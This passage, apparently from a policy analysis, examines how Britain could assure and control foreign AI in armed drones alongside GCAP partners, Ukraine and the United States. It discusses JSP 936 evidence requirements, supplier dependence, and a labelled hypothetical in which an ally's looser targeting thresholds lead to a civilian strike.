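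Japan told the UN in the same year that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It has long argued that rules will work only if the countries with the relevant technology accept them, which is also one of Britain's main arguments. Unlike Italy, Japan co-sponsored the draft articles of March 2023 with Britain.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidance in June 2025 on AI in equipment under research and development. Officials classify each project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical review that covers matters such as clear human responsibility. The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

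The Japanese guidance is firmer than JSP 936 in one respect, because JSP 936 has five risk ratings but no list of forbidden systems. A drone that patrols within limits set by a commander has some human involvement, but Japanese officials would still have to decide whether it was enough. The Japanese guidance also concerns development, so it does not settle how a Japanese pilot may use a drone in combat.

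### Is there a common rule for GCAP?

The three governments have published no common rule on autonomy. The treaty they signed in December 2023 set up an organisation to manage the fighter programme but does not specify who may authorise a drone to fire. The four countries that build the Typhoon share an aircraft but choose their own weapons and rules of engagement, and the Tempest partners will probably do the same.

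The partners may also choose different drones. Leonardo, the main Italian company in GCAP, formed a joint venture with the Turkish drone maker Baykar in 2025. Japan and the United States agreed in December 2023 to jointly research AI for drones that could accompany Japan's next fighter. The partners could agree on one design, but otherwise a British pilot might see drones from three countries on the same display.

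Partners that follow different rules would need to agree on what each command means. If a pilot presses "engage", one country's drone might propose a target and wait, while another's might attack the first match it finds.

### Foreign companies and Storm Fighter

The ministry has not published a list of bidders for Storm Fighter. Shone (*Anduril*, 2026) reported in August that the American company Anduril was one of four firms the ministry had selected for a "wingman" project. Jennings explains that the Navy and the Army have separate requirements for similar drones, so that project may not be Storm Fighter.

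Anduril makes the YFQ-44A, the drone that an F-22 pilot controlled in October 2026. Anduril's Lattice software linked British Army equipment in an exercise in Estonia, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. The same exercise used Altra, from the German company Helsing, to identify targets. The exercise shows that British forces are willing to use foreign AI in targeting, but it doesn't show what they would let that AI do on an armed jet.

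The company that builds a drone may not write the software that flies it. The US Air Force has paired the YFQ-44A with autonomy software from another firm, Shield AI. A British manufacturer may also have foreign partners. In September 2025 BAE Systems and the American company Lockheed Martin agreed to design autonomous aircraft together for expected British requirements (Jennings, 2025, *DSEI 2025*). BAE has disclosed so little about Brontanax's autonomy that outsiders cannot tell whether any of it is American.

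### What evidence could Britain demand?

Under JSP 936, AI from a supplier must meet the same standard of confidence as AI the ministry develops itself. Suppliers must show that they are competent and must justify their confidence in any open-source or other third-party software they include. The ministry warns that its teams may need to do extra work if a supplier's evidence falls short.

| Evidence | What JSP 936 requires | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
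|---|---|---|---|
| History of the training data | The team must assure and document it | Images from only one place, or tampering | Wrong labels, unless somebody checks the images |
| Known errors and weaknesses | The risk owner must have suitable access before reusing a model | A vehicle that the model often misidentifies | Faults that the supplier has not found |
| Source code and algorithms | Contracts should consider access | Hidden remote commands, or a badly written area limit | Most of what a neural network has learned |
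| Tests after an update | The team must test old and new behaviour | A new version that has become worse at an old task | Conditions that nobody tested |

For target recognition, a working copy of the software may be more useful than its source code. British testers could run thousands of their own images through it and count the mistakes, even if they could not read the network. Source code matters more for conventional functions, such as the program that prevents a weapon from being used outside a permitted area.

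Suppliers and their governments may refuse to share source code. Britain spent years pressing for the F-35's code and in 2006 threatened to abandon the purchase. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would receive the code, and that the Americans would instead set up a facility to reprogram the jets. Britain bought the aircraft anyway. Britain might have a stronger position with Storm Fighter if Brontanax gives it a realistic alternative to a foreign drone.

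The RAF would need to check every software update. It could insist that its drones reject any new version without a digital signature from a British office, which would sign only versions it had tested. This would stop a supplier from changing the targeting software without British approval, but it would not help the RAF correct a fault. If British testers found that the software mistook crane lorries for radars and the supplier took four months to retrain it, the RAF would meanwhile have to ground the drones, require a pilot to approve every shot, or keep the drones away from areas with crane lorries.

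### Ukraine's battlefield data

On 24 August 2026 Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. It will make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, which trains software on footage from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the platform was developed from five million labelled battlefield images.

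The first pilot projects are modest, with one turning buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at a military base and another exploring low-power chips for drones and robots. But three days after the signing, a defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Such uses could eventually include software for an armed drone.

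The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* provides for "joint assurance" and respects each country's sovereignty over its data. It is not legally binding, and the two governments promised further arrangements within a few months. Those arrangements could settle how much British engineers may inspect.

Access to the images matters because the UK Ministry of Defence requires a record of where data came from, starting at the point of collection. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the platform trains partners' models without sharing the raw data, according to Ground News' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. This protects Ukrainian secrets but makes mistakes harder to find. If 1% of the five million labels were wrong, the software would learn from 50,000 false examples. Britain could ask to check a random sample of a few thousand images,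 perhaps in Ukraine, and then test the finished model on images it had collected itself.

The pictures may also suit some aircraft better than others. JSP 936 gives the example of training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the final system. Footage from a small drone just above the trees may be a poor guide to what a jet's sensors record from several kilometres up.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that models trained on the data identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Großwald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* describes this figure as unaudited. Even if it is accurate, it covers only the share of enemy targets found. Software that marked every vehicle on a road as hostile would find every enemy vehicle there, so the RAF would also need to know how often the models mark civilian vehicles as hostile.

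### Dependence on the United States

Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States on 22 September. It links the Pentagon's AI office with Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), whose early priorities include AI-enabled swarms, according to GovCon Exec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. The partners want systems that can work together at sea and in the air. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

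At the same time, the government disclosed that Excalibur, a British-built uncrewed submarine, had fired an American torpedo in UK waters, which officials called a first for either country. The two countries can therefore already fire one's weapon from the other's uncrewed vehicle, but a trial in home waters shows little about how they would authorise an attack.

Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that American defence technology is the most advanced but that relying on it takes away some of Britain's sovereignty. He thinks Britain can develop its own AI without losing its autonomy or the alliance. Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain's reliance on American technology to continue, and describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster about an ally that some policymakers no longer trust. Lord Robertson, a former head of NATO, has pointed to American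 tariffs, threats to seize Greenland and the failure to consult Britain before the Iran war, according to Chatham House's *Lord Robertson* (2026).

Companies deny that they would switch off an ally's software. After disruptions to the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine, the American firm Palantir said in October that its AI system for NATO had no kill switch (Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026)). Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that European defence ministries are still looking for alternatives.

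A supplier can have power over a drone even without a kill switch, because it can delay an update or its government can refuse an export licence for one. JSP 936 therefore recommends checking whether foreign export controls would leave Britain free to maintain, modify and operate its AI. A drone whose targeting software changes without the RAF's knowledge is a greater danger to human control than one that stops working.

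Britain has begun to make suppliers easier to replace. On 2 December the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British firm, for technology that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems around them, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). This could support Tinline's case, since Britain might put its own target recogniser in an American aircraft. Each new combination would still need testing, because a model that works well with one camera may fail with another.

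### Illustration: an ally's drone and a British pilot

A British Typhoon pilot takes control of an ally's drone and orders it to find air-defence radars in a valley. The pilot expects to approve each shot, as with the RAF's own drones on this mission. The ally has instead set the drone to attack anything its software scores above 80% as a radar, unless a building stands within 100 metres. The drone destroys a grain lorry that scored 84%, 150 metres from a farm. The RAF's settings would have required a score of at least 95%, a distance of at least 300 metres from any building, and the pilot's approval.

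Allies have already practised parts of this invented case. In the first AI trial under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, the partners swapped AI models and retrained them in flight (Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial*). In another trial, drones from the three countries exchanged "data and control", according to the UK government. In June 2026, the three countries' soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets autonomously over Salisbury Plain (Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026)).

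The lower threshold could matter a great deal. If 0.5% of civilian vehicles score above 95%, a drone that examines 200 of them would wrongly mark one on average under the British setting, as in the earlier road patrol. If 2% score above 80%, it would mark four under the ally's:

200 × 0.02 = 4

Responsibility would depend partly on what the pilot knew. A pilot who had been told that the drone would fire by itself gave it area permission and should have judged the danger to civilians in the whole valley. If the pilot reasonably expected to approve each shot, he or she did not knowingly give that permission, so more of the blame would fall on the planners who failed to compare the settings. The ally's commander would also have to answer for choosing the settings. Both states might be responsible under international law, because a state is responsible for what its own forces do and can share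 responsibility if it knowingly helps another state break the law.

JSP 936 should have exposed the difference beforehand. It requires the RAISO's check wherever Britain is to "make use of" foreign AI, and a British pilot who sends a drone to look for targets is using its AI in any ordinary sense. The ministry could argue that the ally was still the user because it owned the drone and chose its settings, in which case nobody in Britain would have had to check them.

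Existing practice offers only part of a solution. In coalition air campaigns, each country usually has a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse a mission for that country's aircraft. This would let the ally reject a British order, but the British pilot could still be unaware of the 80% threshold. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is a closer model. It lets Britain fight beside allies that use these weapons, but forbids Britain to expressly request them when it has sole control over the choice of munition. A similar rule could let British pilots fly with an ally's drones but not order them to attack under settings that Britain would reject.

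The two air forces could also agree to use the stricter setting whenever one directs the other's drone. The drone would transmit its settings when the pilot took control, and the Typhoon would block any attack order if those settings were too loose. The ally might not want to reveal its thresholds, since an enemy could exploit them. If so, the pilot could use the drone's sensors and jammer while an officer from the ally's forces authorised the drone's weapons.

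If a Japanese pilot directed an RAF Storm Fighter, Britain could lock the drone so that it fired only with a British officer's approval. If Britain sold the drone to Japan, the Japanese air force would choose the settings, and the RAISO would have to judge before the sale how Japan was likely to use it.
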